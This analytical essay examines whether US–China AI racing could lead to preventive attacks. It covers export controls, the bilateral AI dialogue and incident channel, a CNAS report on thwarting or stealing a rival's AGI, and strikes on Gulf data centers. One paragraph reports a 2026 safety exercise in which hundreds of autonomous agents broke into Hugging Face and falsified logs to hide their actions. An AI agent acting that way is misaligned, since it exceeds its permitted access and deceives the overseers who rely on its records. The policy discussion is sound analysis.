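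In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to pace its progress. Trump replied that a smart president was the only safeguard AI needed. Later that month, a day after the White House announced the dialogue with China, Trump said the United States would not slow down. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, although he also said in November that "we have to watch it."

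These remarks are good evidence that Trump does not want to slow down. They are weaker evidence of how he would treat a defeated rival, because he was rejecting regulation and an American executive's proposal, and China was not offering mutual limits at the time. A cautious Chinese official might still conclude that Trump would reject an offer of mutual limits, and become somewhat more worried about what he wants the lead for.

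Other American politicians want limits on AI. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to Alexandr Wang's essay on the loss of human control. Wang is Meta's chief AI officer and proposed MAIM with two co-authors. Because American politicians disagree, China can hope that a later American government will be more willing to accept limits, but it can't be sure that any limits Trump accepted would outlast him.

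Washington's actions on chips probably matter more to Beijing than its slogans. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on November 16, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind."

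Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. From Beijing's point of view, a rival is ahead, intends to stay ahead and is restricting the equipment China needs to catch up. This is relevant to the third step, the expectation of falling far behind, because the controls will weaken China's hope of catching up if they work as intended.

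In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He presents this as an obstacle to cooperation, but that belief is also a reason for China not to attack.

Export controls resemble preventive action, because one state uses them to keep another from growing stronger. Unlike sabotage, they destroy nothing in China, since the United States only withholds its own goods and those of countries that cooperate with it. China also restricts exports. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and that its Commerce Ministry had threatened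 countermeasures against the chip rules. Gallium and germanium are used in some kinds of chips. So far China has used these controls to retaliate in a trade dispute, but a government that wanted to slow an American AI project could try them long before it considered a cyberattack.

### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The first dialogue took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN.

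Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. As it ended, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House promised another meeting by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November and cover the risks and benefits of AI.

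Bessent described the American aims in a speech on November 10, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik covered in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the dialogue should protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. UDN reports that they had confirmed the next round for November 27. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or what it produced.

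The most specific agreement so far came from the leaders themselves. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting included this. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The agreement therefore rests on one American official's account, and its terms are too vague for either side to check.

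If the agreement holds, it limits how AI is used, but only narrowly. It might prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake. It would do little to reassure a state that feared domination, because the state leading in AI could use it to design an attack, find the targets and guide the weapons, and still have a human give the order.

The incident channel could do more to avert a preventive attack, but it isn't yet clear what the two governments would have to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.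 Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

An accident in July 2026 showed why they might need such a channel. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing could reasonably have suspected the American government. A quick warning might have stopped it from retaliating. But a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, so the channel would be most useful if each side could support its explanations with technical evidence.

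The dialogue is mainly relevant to the last step of the claim, whether acting early looks better to the rival than waiting. Regular contact may make a rival more willing to wait, and it gives both governments a place to propose mutual limits if they ever want to. Nothing announced so far would slow either side's development of powerful AI. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support. The AI talks are part of the trade negotiations, so they could suffer if the dispute over chips and minerals gets worse.

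### American planning for a Chinese lead

CNAS considers a future in which China is about to develop AGI or has already done so. It makes no prediction that this will happen. Among its recommendations to American policymakers are two that bear on preventive action:

- They should conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI.
- They should prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

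The first recommendation is only to study an option. An exercise might show that every form of intervention would fail or lead to a disastrous war, and officials would be better off learning this before a real attack. But preparing for an attack can make one easier to carry out. Jacob Stokes, the report's lead author, said at an online event the week after publication that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Once they agree on that, a future president who wants to attack will face fewer obstacles.

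*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage from the body of the report about how a state that has fallen behind might try to sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattacks. In the passage, Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as calling missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. The decision rule puts a worried rival's options in the same order.

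TechRadar's headline misrepresents this list of options as advice to bomb China. The article also says Stokes considers AGI inevitable, although CNAS only assumes it for the sake of argument.

Many of CNAS's conclusions weaken the case for an attack. It argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power and influence, and might fail. AGI may also arrive so gradually that nobody can say when it has happened, so a government could not tell how long it had left to act. CNAS wants Washington to discuss AGI with Beijing and to develop a better way of tracking the resources and performance of frontier systems. This tracking could help governments verify a treaty or decide when to attack.

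The feared leader here is China, so the United States would have the motive for preventive action. It would hardly be accommodating, since its current government has rejected limits while the country is ahead. The report is therefore better evidence for the last step of the claim than for the second. It shows that at least some former American officials think a rival's lead could be dangerous enough to justify planning an attack, but not that the American government has adopted their recommendations.

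China's state-run Global Times responded in an editorial, calling talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism." It noted that both countries have nuclear weapons and said that China would not let "this fantasy" succeed. It also argued that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labeled a strategic threat. The same argument would be an equally strong objection to a Chinese attack on American data centers.

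The editorial also exaggerated how close the report was to official policy. It noted that one founder of CNAS later coordinated Asia policy at the White House, and warned that extreme ideas might pass from the think tank into government. Stokes had compared AI with nuclear weapons, which an earlier generation of officials had to understand before they could make policy about them, and said that the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications." The editorial misread this quote as an admission that he had sought policy impact from the start.

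An American think tank proposed an exercise, some Western news sites reported it as a call to consider bombing, and a Chinese state newspaper presented it as a sign of American intentions. Neither the think tank's report nor the newspaper's editorial is a statement of government policy, but the episode suggests how planning can add to a rival's fears. If Chinese officials interpret the proposal as the newspaper did, they may think the United States is more aggressive than it is, and plan accordingly.

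### Attacks on data centers

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Amazon said drones had directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Iranian state media said Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because of its support for the American military. TechRadar claims the attacks knocked American warfighting capabilities offline, but gives no details.

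These attacks show that a state can hit large commercial data centers in a war without the most advanced weapons. This matters for AI because American companies are building some of their largest new data centers in the Gulf, within range of Iranian drones and missiles. Sites in the American or Chinese interior would be much harder for an enemy to reach.

Iran was already at war when it attacked these sites, and its stated motive was to weaken the forces it was fighting, so the attacks were not preventive in the sense of the claim. The sites provided ordinary cloud services, and nothing suggests that Iran thought anyone was using them to build AGI. Iran would probably have had the same reason to attack if the United States had accepted limits on AI years before. These attacks therefore do not count as a harm from racing, and neither do attacks on AI sites in a war over Taiwan.

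No government is publicly known to have sabotaged another country's AI project to slow it down. This is only weak evidence that none has tried, since both the attacker and the victim might want to keep sabotage secret. Stuxnet was damaging Iranian centrifuges for months before outside researchers discovered it.

There is more public evidence of theft. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with economic espionage, accusing him of taking secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit China. If the charges are true, he was trying to help the side that was behind catch up. CNAS's advice to prepare to steal Chinese AGI suggests that the United States might do the same if it were behind.
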